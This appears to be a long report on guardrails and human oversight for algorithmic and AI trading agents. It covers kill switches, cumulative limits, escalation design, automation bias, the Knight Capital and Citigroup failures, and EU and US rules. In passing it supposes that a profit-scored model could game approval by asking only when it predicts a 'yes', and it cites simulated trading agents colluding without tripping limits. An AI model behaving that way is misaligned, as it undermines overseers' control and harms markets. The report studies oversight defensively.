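A rule that slows the algorithm by limiting only its messages can still let it place large orders. A model cut from 20 orders a second to one, with a cap of 5,000 shares an order, can still offer $200,000 of stock a second, or $12 million a minute. Halving the volume cap is a better way to slow it, because that cap counts shares.

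Cancelling orders takes time, and some may fill first. Suppose the model has open orders to sell 12,000 shares when the system cancels them, and buyers take 5,000 before the cancellations arrive. A fallback that assumes all 12,000 are unsold will later sell 5,000 shares that the firm does not have. The fallback therefore has to treat the shares in each order as sold until the exchange confirms that order's cancellation.

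The fallback for the $20 million sale is a schedule that sells the remaining shares at an even rate. If it takes over at 11:00 with 380,000 shares and 300 minutes left, it sells about 1,267 shares a minute, or 5% of ordinary volume. This works only if the number of shares left is correct and the account is in a safe state. Safe here means recoverable in the Simplex sense, with enough time left for the schedule to finish. An account that has only stopped sending orders may not be safe.

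AllPath's fallback instead reduces the agent's autonomy while trading continues. For five weeks, the agent could change its own trading rules without approval. If the account had fallen by more than a set fraction from its peak, each change would again have needed the operator's approval until the operator reset the system. The account never fell that far, so Zhang calls this safeguard untested.

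EU rules require firms with trading algorithms to have a kill switch, which can cover one algorithm or the whole firm. Stopping one algorithm disrupts less trading, but somebody has to know which algorithm is at fault. A firm-level switch needs no diagnosis, but it also stops every program that is working properly. Neither switch sells any shares, so if either is used at 11:00, the firm still has $15.2 million of stock. The firm also needs a separate way to send orders by hand, since the switch would otherwise block the orders that reduce its risk.

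### Why trading has no neutral stop

When a guardrail stops a trading program, the firm still holds positions that gain and lose value. Suppose a program is set to buy $5 million of one bank's shares and sell short $5 million of a rival's, so that a fall in the whole market costs the firm little. If the guardrail stops the program after the purchase but before the short sale, the firm holds $5 million of bank shares without a hedge. If those shares then fall 3% with the market, the firm loses $150,000, which the short position would have roughly offset.

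AllPath had a small version of this problem when it held a stock and options on that stock. The stock rule sold the shares, but the option rule could not close the options because a program it needed had disappeared from AllPath's computer. The option rule tried and failed 18 times, and the options stayed open without the stock for two and a half hours.

Closing the position avoids this exposure, but selling quickly can be expensive. To sell 380,000 shares in ten minutes, the firm would have to sell 38,000 a minute, when the whole market normally trades about 25,600. If that pushed its average price 2% below $40, the sale would cost $304,000. If the firm instead waited half an hour for a person, and the stock's price typically moves 2% in a day, the typical move during the wait would be 2% × √(30/390), or about 0.55%. On $15.2 million that is about $84,000, and it is as likely to be a gain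 as a loss. (The 2% figures are invented.) A forced sale is worth its cost only if the firm has reason to expect a much larger loss, for example because it has sold crash insurance or trades with borrowed money.

An automatic sale triggered by a loss limit also pushes the price down, which increases the loss that triggered it.

### Blocking or allowing while a decision is pending

While a flagged order waits for a person, the system can either hold it or let it through. Let *q* be the probability that the order is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful order goes through and *D* the cost of delaying a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when

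qH > (1 − q)D, which means q > D / (H + D).

If an order could lose $200,000 and would cost $1,000 to delay, the firm should block it whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.5%. For the missing half of the bank trade, if a delay could cost $150,000 and a mistaken order $5,000, the firm should block the order only when it is at least 97% likely to be wrong.

This suggests blocking orders that add risk and allowing orders that reduce it. AllPath does something similar. Its limits on order value never block an order that closes an option position because, Zhang argues, a gate that can trap the operator in a position is itself a hazard. A cap on the number of trades a day still applies, so the gate could still trap the operator on a busy day. The exemption is sensible for a small account that does not move prices, but it would be a mistake in the $20 million sale, where every order reduces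 the holding and the danger is selling too fast.

The default also depends on how an engineer writes the rule. When a calculation fails, computers commonly store the result as a special value, "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. If an order's size has this value, the rule "block if the size exceeds the cap" lets the order through, while "allow only if the size is at most the cap" blocks it, even though the two rules appear to mean the same thing. AllPath's price feed once returned an invalid number of this sort for a previous closing price, and a check on incoming data caught it.

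Letting a system's actions continue by default until a person responds can be expensive when the data are wrong. On 15 February 2026, a misconfigured component at Moonwell, a crypto platform where users borrow against deposits, reported a price of about $1 for a coin worth over $2,000. The platform treated the loans against that coin as undersecured, and other people's trading bots seized the deposits. According to AzerNEWS's *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026), the team noticed quickly, but its rules required special approvals for urgent changes, and the losses reached about $1.8 million. The article attributes the loss to AI, though it describes an ordinary configuration error. A rule already in place to suspend seizures after a 99.9% fall in a reported price would have needed no approval.

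A blocked order goes stale while it waits for approval. In AllPath, the operator's first six decisions on changes to trading rules took a median of 8.8 hours, longer than a US trading session. People would presumably decide faster about a single order, but its price can still be out of date within minutes. A blocked order therefore needs an expiry time, and the guardrail has to check the order again when somebody approves it.

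### Thirty seconds at 20 orders a second

Suppose the firm selling the 500,000 shares has only one rule, the cap of 5,000 shares an order, and the model malfunctions in a way that keeps every order at the cap. If it sends *r* orders a second of *n* shares each at price *p*, and a person takes *T* seconds to stop it, the value of the orders is

E = r × n × p × T = 20 × 5,000 × $40 × T = $4 million × T.

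With a delay of 30 seconds, E is $120 million. The model offers the whole holding in the first five seconds, and the 2.5 million shares it offers after that would be short sales. Buyers would not take nearly that many, but that does not control the risk, because the attempt to sell them could make the price collapse.

The firm could tighten the cap, but the right cap depends on *T*, which the firm cannot control. To keep E below $500,000, it would need a cap of 20 shares an order if the person took 30 seconds to act, and two shares if the person took five minutes.

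A cumulative limit such as the volume rule keeps the total to about $512,000 whether a person arrives after 30 seconds or after five minutes. If nobody comes for an hour, the total rises to about $6.1 million, so the firm also needs a limit with no time window, such as the rule against selling more than remains. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that ESMA, the EU markets regulator, said in a February 2026 briefing that it expects firms to run cumulative checks, so that slicing an order does not get round a limit.

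The cap on a single order is still necessary. In February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire cryptocurrency holdings instead of a small tip. The holdings were worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. Finder notes that this happened before anyone could react. The whole loss came from one transfer, so a limit on repeated transfers would have taken effect too late.

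Cumulative limits also have to act without a person and count correctly. The Hong Kong broker Bright Smart introduced a pre-trade control on wash trades, in which the same owner is buyer and seller, but staff had to block the trades manually and did so only after a second instance. The firm counted all of an account's wash trades in a day as one instance, so a client could make any number on the first day without being blocked. The Standard's *SFC fines Bright Smart Securities $2.8m for internal control failures* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator found 1,021 pairs of wash trades between November 2023 and September 2025, some from before the control existed, and fined the firm HK$2.8 million.

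### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what happened in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

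The router, called SMARS, took each incoming "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges. Its code still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop the child orders once they had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders if activated.

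In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to launch on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

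From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders while processing 212 small customer orders. This led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

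Knight had several controls, and none of them stopped the orders.

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Checks on customer orders | They came before the router, which created the faulty orders |
| Price cap, 9.5% from the best bid or offer | It did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction, such as these 212 |
| $2 million gross limit on the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight could not match to a customer order | Knight had not linked the account to any automatic block on orders |
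| PMON, the main position monitor | It relied on people watching it, displayed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when volume was high |

By the end, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Together these were more than 3,300 times the $2 million limit on the 33 Account. If the positions had built up evenly, they would have passed that limit within the first second. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have let nearly all the orders through. The SEC singles out Knight's lack of a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have worked like the rule against selling more than remains.

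Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the open. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large ones came from, and Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then also started running Power Peg, in effect a fallback that nobody had tested since 2005.

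Disconnecting the router would have left Knight with whatever it had already bought and sold short. If Knight had disconnected it after one minute, those unwanted positions would have totaled about $150 million instead of $6.65 billion, assuming they built up at an even pace. The forced trading had also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

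Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

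The router contained no learned model. Engineers had written its code and could have worked out what Power Peg would do, so the case is not evidence of how often learned models fail. The case does show that readable code does not protect a firm that has no automatic limit on its total exposure. Such a limit would have worked even if nobody had found the cause. This matters more with a learned model, because its failure may not come from a faulty line of code that engineers can find.

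### Forced closing on 10 October 2025

Knight's position limit triggered no automatic action. Automatic controls did act in the crypto crash of 10 October 2025, which shows how closing a position can affect its owner. More than $19 billion of leveraged positions closed in roughly a day after the US threatened 100% tariffs on China, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). These were exchanges' controls on their customers rather than a firm's limits on its own model, but the responses are similar.

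Many of the positions were perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and have no expiry date. A trader deposits collateral, and the exchange closes the position if the collateral falls too low. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* describes how the exchange Hyperliquid does this in steps. The exchange first sends an ordinary market order. If too few buyers respond and the account falls below two-thirds of the required margin, a backstop fund takes over the position. If that is not enough, the exchange closes the position against traders on the other side, who are making money. Traders call this last step auto-deleveraging.

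The early steps depend on buyers, and on 10 October the number of bitcoins on offer or wanted at the best prices fell by more than 90% on major exchanges. Exchanges therefore resorted to auto-deleveraging, which damaged hedged accounts. For example, a trader might own $1 million of a coin and have an equal short position in futures. If the price falls 40%, the trader loses $400,000 on the coin and gains the same amount on the short position. If the exchange then closes the short position, the trader keeps the gain but has $600,000 of the coin with no hedge, and a further 20% fall costs $120,000. Sentora's *Weekly Key Metrics* reports that traders in this situation rushed to open new short positions, which pushed prices down further.

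Auto-deleveraging protected exchanges, as intended, and FTI Consulting considers it better for them than a default. But it may have closed far more of traders' positions than necessary. Tarun Chitra, chief executive of the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, estimated that it took $650 million too much from profitable traders' positions, 28 times the potential bad debt, according to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. This is a single estimate, which Chitra published alongside his own replacement algorithms.

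Some closures also happened because collateral was valued at a misleading price. The stablecoin USDe, meant to be worth $1, fell to around $0.65 on the exchange Binance while trading much closer to $1 elsewhere. Many leveraged products valued collateral at the price on their own exchange. An account that needed $80,000 of collateral and held 100,000 USDe would have kept its positions at a price of $0.99 but lost them at $0.65. Several large exchanges have since announced steps towards using prices from more than one market.

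## Handing the decision to a human

An automatic response gives a person time to settle what the rules can't. How much that person helps depends on when they see the case, what they know about it, and how many other cases they have that day.

### Approval, supervision and review

A firm can involve people before, during or after a program's trades.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Time to decide | Example in the $20 million sale |
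|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Agrees before anything happens | Minutes to hours | Raising the volume cap from 10% to 20% |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Watches the program and can slow or stop it | Seconds to minutes | Switching from the model to the fixed schedule |
| Review afterwards | Inspects completed trades and changes the rules for next time | Hours to days | Finding that the model traded at the cap all afternoon |

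Human approval suits slow decisions. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each order can review 195 orders in a 390-minute session. The selling program can send 468,000 in that time, so the firm would need 2,400 reviewers, and every order would be two minutes out of date when it reached the market. For a fast program, people can approve the plan and the limits but not the individual orders.

Supervision suits faster trading if hard limits cap the loss while the person reacts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts both monitoring and intervening as parts of overseeing a running system, so a risk manager who can see the trades but cannot stop them is not supervising in this sense. But automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at the work fades, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 and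 *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises. For example, a trader who has not sold a large holding by hand for two years may have to do it on the day the program fails.

Review afterwards is the only form that works at any speed, but it cannot undo a trade.

### What an escalation message must contain

Suppose the firm adds a rule that pauses the sale and alerts a named trader if the price falls 3% below its opening level. At 11:20 the stock falls from $40.00 to $38.40 on a rumour, with 350,000 shares unsold. The trader needs five pieces of information.

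| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule that fired | Pause if the price falls 3% below the open |
| Measured value | Down 4.0%, from $40.00 to $38.40 |
| Exposure | 350,000 shares, worth $13.4 million, and no open orders |
| Default if nobody answers | Resume on the fixed schedule, about 1,273 shares a minute |
| Deadline | 11:25 |

Given the rule and the measured value, the trader can confirm the breach in seconds and spend the remaining time on the rumour, which the rule doesn't account for. The default and the deadline make clear what happens if the trader is on the phone and can't respond.

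The firm can work out how much time it has. If the price typically moves 2% in a day, it typically moves 0.23% in five minutes, and probably more after a shock. On this holding, a 0.23% move is a gain or loss of about $30,000. The schedule has to start by about 1:43 p.m., because after that it would need more than 10% of ordinary volume to finish by the close.

The figures the human sees also have to be current and correctly labelled. In AllPath, the personal trading agent that Zhang ran with simulated money, an order sent on a Monday at 16:27 appeared on screen as filled at that time. It was not filled until Tuesday at 09:34, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours. Zhang redesigned the approval screen to show the price when the rule fired, the live price and the change between them.

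More information does not always help people find mistakes. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports a test of how well consumers could spot errors in AI-assisted credit decisions. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian industry association AFIA, listing the data the algorithm used made it harder for consumers to notice wrong inputs but helped them challenge faulty logic. The test was on consumers rather than traders, but the result is a reason to test a message on its readers before relying on it.

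### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, *d* the chance that the reviewer stops it if it is, and *L* the loss if it goes through. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The review saves the difference, so it pays when

p × d × L > c,

where *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay to harmless orders.

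Suppose a firm sends 100,000 orders a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its rule flags 9 of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. The rule classifies almost every order correctly, but only 9 of its 109 flags, about 8%, are for harmful orders. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag needs about 3.6 hours a day.

If *L* is $20,000 and a review costs $100, the value of the review depends mainly on the reviewer.

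| Chance that the reviewer stops a harmful order | Saved per flag | Saved per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $1,321 | $144,000 | $10,900 |
| 0.05 | $83 | $9,000 | $10,900 |

The break-even point is a *d* of about 0.06, so even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. A reviewer who approves nearly everything adds too little to be worth having, but may be hard to recognise, because approving all 109 flags would be right 92% of the time.

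The average value of a flag is a poor guide to how sensitive the rule should be. Suppose a stricter threshold catches the tenth harmful order but flags 1% of the harmless orders instead of 0.1%. There are now about 1,010 flags, and with *d* still at 0.8 the average review saves $158, which is more than it costs. But the stricter threshold adds about 901 flags to catch one more harmful order, and reviewing these saves an average of only about $18 each. The firm would lose money on the added reviews as a whole, even if the reviewer stayed as careful with 1,010 flags as with 109, which is unlikely.

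The formula assumes that a flagged order goes through if nobody reviews it. If the system blocks flagged orders by default, the block already prevents the harm, and a reviewer can only help by releasing harmless orders. If each harmless order released is worth $500, releasing all of them gains an average of $459 per flag. A reviewer with a *d* of 0.8 also lets a fifth of the harmful orders through, which costs $330 and reduces the gain to $128, barely above the cost of the review. A careless reviewer with a *d* of 0.05 would lose the firm about $1,110 per flag before wages, so the firm would do better with no reviewer.

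Hard limits also reduce the number of cases worth escalating. In the $20 million sale, no order can exceed 5,000 shares or be priced more than 1% from the midpoint, so a badly priced order loses about $2,000 at most. With the same *p* and a careful reviewer, checking it saves about $132. Reviewing the 4% fall in price, with $13.4 million still to sell, is a much better use of the trader's time.

A firm with a long queue can sort it by *p* × *d* × *L*. In May 2018, staff at Citigroup's London trading subsidiary worked through rejected orders one after another, because the monitoring system neither ranked them by size nor linked related orders. A client wanted to move shares from one account to another through a matching purchase and sale, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resent part of the purchase but saw the rejected sale only after the market had closed. The unmatched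 purchase of 2 million shares pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning. The firm lost $2.7 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

### Learning to defer

In research on learning to defer, a model learns from data which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. It should pass a case on when the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking is lower than its own:

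p(1 − d)L + c < pL.

This is the same condition as *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, except that the model estimates *p* and *d* separately for each case. A reviewer might stop 95% of orders with a misplaced decimal point but only 10% of orders that form part of a slow manipulation. With the other numbers unchanged, a review would save about $1,570 for the misplaced decimal point and $165 for the manipulation. Uncertainty alone is therefore a bad reason to escalate, since asking a person who is just as uncertain as the machine only adds delay.

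People's responses are partly predictable. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites earlier findings that whether people accept an algorithm's recommendation depends largely on their confidence in their own decision. It models this behaviour to improve the combined results of the person and the algorithm. In trading, a program separate from the trading model should make such predictions, because a model scored on profit could improve its score by asking for approval when it predicts the reviewer will say yes.

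In *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, Sarkar (2026) tried to measure and train the decision to escalate. The test harness covers questions about UK financial rules, not trades. An agent can look up a rule, cite it, answer the question or pass it to a qualified person. Each task has a label for whether the agent should escalate it. For example, the agent should escalate a request for a guaranteed return. A separate hand-written supervisor blocks any answer that cites no rule, and escalates the question instead.

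On 12 tasks with a deliberately weak agent, the supervisor raised the share of cases correctly escalated from zero to 67% and cut unsafe actions from 33% to 8%. Sarkar then trained a small language model and tested it in two runs with the same code, tasks and random seed.

| Share of the cases needing escalation that the model escalated | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 100% | 50% |
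| After training on answer quality | 50% | 100% |
| After training on when to escalate | Not tested | No measurable change |

Training on answer quality appeared to harm escalation in one run and improve it in the other. But there were only eight tasks, and the task generator was set to make just two of them cases for escalation. Each 50-point change therefore came from a single answer. Sarkar rightly concludes that a test this small can't separate the effect of training from chance. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a system that escalates 80% of the cases it should from one that escalates 60% takes roughly 80 such cases for each system.

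The supervisor never intervened in either run. Both the trained and untrained models cited a rule in every answer, which was enough to pass the check even if the answer was wrong.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

One of Citigroup's London traders approved the sale of $196 billion of shares by mistake, even though the bank had soft limits, hard limits, a confirmation screen and two teams watching for trouble. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice describe what happened.

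The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge for a client's trade. The usual tool for working out such a basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a field that multiplies the units by the index price. Its data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended size. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

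At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 for hard limits and 646 for soft ones. It showed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down. Reading the whole list at one line a second would have taken 12 minutes. The most useful warning compared the basket's total value with a soft limit of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list and contained no figure, only the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft warnings.

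The next screen did display the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
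| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The bank sold only $1.4 billion, mainly because a VWAP algorithm spread the orders over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

The monitoring teams did not stop the sale. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed its work to another desk six minutes before the trader entered the basket. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. While the market fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

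The trader found the error at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a large and growing short position where the trader expected a long one. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, just under 14 minutes after selling had begun.

The error cost Citigroup $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined its London subsidiary £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after 30% discounts for settling. The PRA's case covered four years of weak controls and was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

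A single hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had not introduced one in London. A limit on each order relative to the stock's usual daily volume would also have prevented the incident. Other controls were too loose. One suspended sales of a stock after its price had moved 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

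The case is weak evidence about learned models, because a person made the mistake and the algorithm followed its instructions. It is much stronger evidence about human approval. Both approval requests went to the trader who had made the error and believed the order was for $58 million. The second screen showed a correct figure, but it did not change the trader's belief. A better design would have had the trader type in the intended value and the program compare it with the total. It could also have sent the override request to somebody else, with one line instead of 711: "basket total $444 billion, limit $100 million."

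### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a trader approves a bad order because the system recommends it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, such as when a trader fails to notice that the model has stopped selling.

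*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. It found automation bias, which it measured as following incorrect AI advice, at a rate of 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Training and experience did not seem to reduce the cadets' reluctance to follow correct advice. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which may matter more for someone watching a program that is usually right.

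The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Careful review also took more work at Citigroup, where one click could override hundreds of warnings that would have taken much longer to read.

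Automation bias may be a smaller problem for professionals than some of the evidence suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and three others with such experts found only weak evidence of bias. Traders should therefore do better than the typical participant. But Citigroup's trader was a professional doing a familiar task, and a trader reviewing their hundredth false alarm of the day has less reason to pay attention than an expert in a short experiment.

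According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms often cause the opposite error, leading people to stop using a system even when it is right. Citigroup's 711 warnings and Knight Capital's 97 unread e-mails fit this description, but neither case shows how many alerts a person can handle before their attention drops.

The most relevant experiment in finance is about lending. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment in which people evaluated loans with an algorithm's help, and the researchers varied whether those people could see the main factors behind its recommendation. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone, but only when the people were selective about overriding it. Overrides helped mainly where the algorithm's stated factors contradicted each other, and too many overrides made decisions worse. Seeing the factors helped people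 find the contradictions without making them disagree much more often.

This result seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that one AI checker accepted more bad orders after reading the trader's explanation. One possible reason is that a short list of factors is easier to check for contradictions than a persuasive paragraph. The two experiments also had different reviewers, people in one and a language model in the other.

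One way a firm can raise *d* is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The firm can also use these records to measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes counting the cases in which a person starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing a wrong one. It also notes that studies disagree on whether time pressure increases the bias, so a longer deadline may not help by itself.

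*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers train on cases known to be wrong, and that firms not punish them for slowing things down. A trading firm could also add fake harmful orders to the daily queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching the market. Five a day for 20 days would give it 100 tests. If the reviewer stopped 62 of them, *d* would be about 0.62, give or take 10 percentage points. This would show whether the review is worthwhile, which the firm can't learn from the approval rate.

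### AllPath with and without approval

Zhang's AllPath is a rare record of one trading agent that ran both with and without human approval of its rule changes. Each night, a language model reviewed the day and proposed changes to the agent's written trading rules. From 11 to 27 August 2026, the operator had to approve every change. For the next five weeks, until 2 October, changes took effect automatically if they passed the checks in the code.

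The operator approved four of the six changes proposed in the first period. One of the four fixed a serious mistake that the model found in its nightly review. The agent's rules capped positions at numbers such as 12, meaning 12%, but the system stored a 12% position as 0.12, so the caps could never take effect.

The two changes the operator rejected had passed every check in the code. In both, the model proposed buying more of a chip stock whose price had risen too far for the existing rules to trigger a purchase. The operator thought the chip industry moves in cycles and the price would come back down. No one could have written this objection as a limit on order size or position. This does not mean the operator was right, and Zhang does not report what the agent earned.

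The six approval decisions took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, the longest over a weekend. In the second period, changes took effect within about two minutes.

The agent made 56 changes on its own in those five weeks, and the checks rejected none of them. It added 19 new rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. Four of the 11 came from one decision to add the same rule to four strategies. Zhang interprets this as oversight moving from before a change to after it. That seems fair, but the agent could trade for about a week on rules that the operator later removed. This did no harm because the money was simulated. Zhang cautions that a removal does not prove that a rule was bad, since the operator sometimes reorganised a strategy for other reasons.

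Changes that came out of the operator's own chats with the agent still needed approval throughout. The operator approved 53 of these, rejected one and let newer drafts replace the other three. A rate this high could mean that the proposals were good or that the operator had stopped reading them, but the operator had usually discussed the change with the agent first, which offers an innocent explanation. Only 12 stock orders went through the approval queue, and the operator rejected one.

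The operator co-wrote the study, the market changed between the two periods, and no real money was at stake. The study can show that a person caught things the code could not, but it cannot show which arrangement was safer.

### Approving a trade that nobody understands

Brunnermeier is sceptical that human approval gives much control over advanced trading agents. Asking for approval too rarely leaves the agent unchecked when it matters, and asking too often leads people to approve trades without scrutiny. His deeper objection is that approval presupposes understanding. If nobody can explain why the agent proposes a trade, the person who authorises it can't either. Brunnermeier concludes that approval then provides someone to hold liable but no additional control.

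This objection is strong when a person has to judge whether a learned model's trade is a good one, but weaker when they only have to judge a breach of a simple rule. Suppose the model wants to sell 4,000 shares and the log entry reads "Volume rule: 16,000 against a cap of 13,000". The reviewer doesn't need to know why the model chose 4,000. They can check both numbers and then decide whether the firm has a reason of its own to sell faster, such as a large buyer who has just called. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that gives this reply some support, finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. Comparing two numbers is much easier than working out the best way to sell 500,000 shares.

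The reply to Brunnermeier's objection works only if the reviewer refuses any exception they cannot give a reason for. If they approve exceptions because the model is usually right, the objection still applies in full, even with the two numbers in the log.

Refusing by default will also block some excellent trades. Brunnermeier recalls a 2016 game of Go in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake but that later helped AlphaGo win. A reviewer with a veto would probably have blocked that move. A trading firm has to accept that it will miss some good trades this way, but only trades outside its limits, because the model can still make surprising trades within them.

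Human review covers only part of the risk, because a simple rule alerts the reviewer only when the model breaks it. The learning traders that Dou and colleagues simulated could collude without breaking any limit, so no reviewer would have received an alert.

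## What regulators require and who answers for a failure

The law requires firms that trade by algorithm in the EU, the UK or the US to have some of the limits in the guardrail for the $20 million sale. In the EU and the UK, designated people must also decide what happens after certain breaches. The rules apply whatever kind of program produced the order, and they let the firm set nearly all the numerical values.

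### The EU checks

The main EU text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which lawyers call RTS 6. It requires several checks before an order reaches a market:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range. They must work both order by order and over a period of time.
- Maximum order values and volumes stop orders that are unusually large in money or in number of shares.
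- Message limits stop a program from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations.
- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system disables the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The four rules for the $20 million sale would not be enough. The price rule compares each order with the current midpoint, which falls along with the stock, so the firm would also need a collar that covers a period, such as a block on sales more than 3% below the price an hour earlier. It would also need a message limit, because a model could send 6,000 one-share orders in five minutes without breaking any of the four rules. The volume rule already counts orders as soon as the firm sends them, as the regulation requires.

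All of these checks are simple classifiers. The regulation sets no thresholds, so a firm can have every check on the list and still have loose limits. For example, a limit of 50% would count as a price collar, though a supervisor may object to it.

Other provisions require human involvement. If a check blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the firm may override the check only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated individual must authorise it. This procedure suits planned exceptions much better than brief opportunities. If a large buyer's bid lasts only one minute and the volume rule blocks the sale, the trader has to get both the verification and the authorisation within that minute or lose the bid.

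The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of an event. If only the size of each order is capped, a faulty model can offer the whole holding for sale in that time, so the firm also needs a cumulative limit.

The regulation requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's open orders, and the firm must know which algorithm and which trader are responsible for each order. The firm also needs a plan for managing its positions after a shutdown, but it can decide what the plan contains.

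### The US rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) established the US rule for brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. FINRA's *Market Access* explains that the rule effectively ended "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reached the exchange without first passing the broker's checks.

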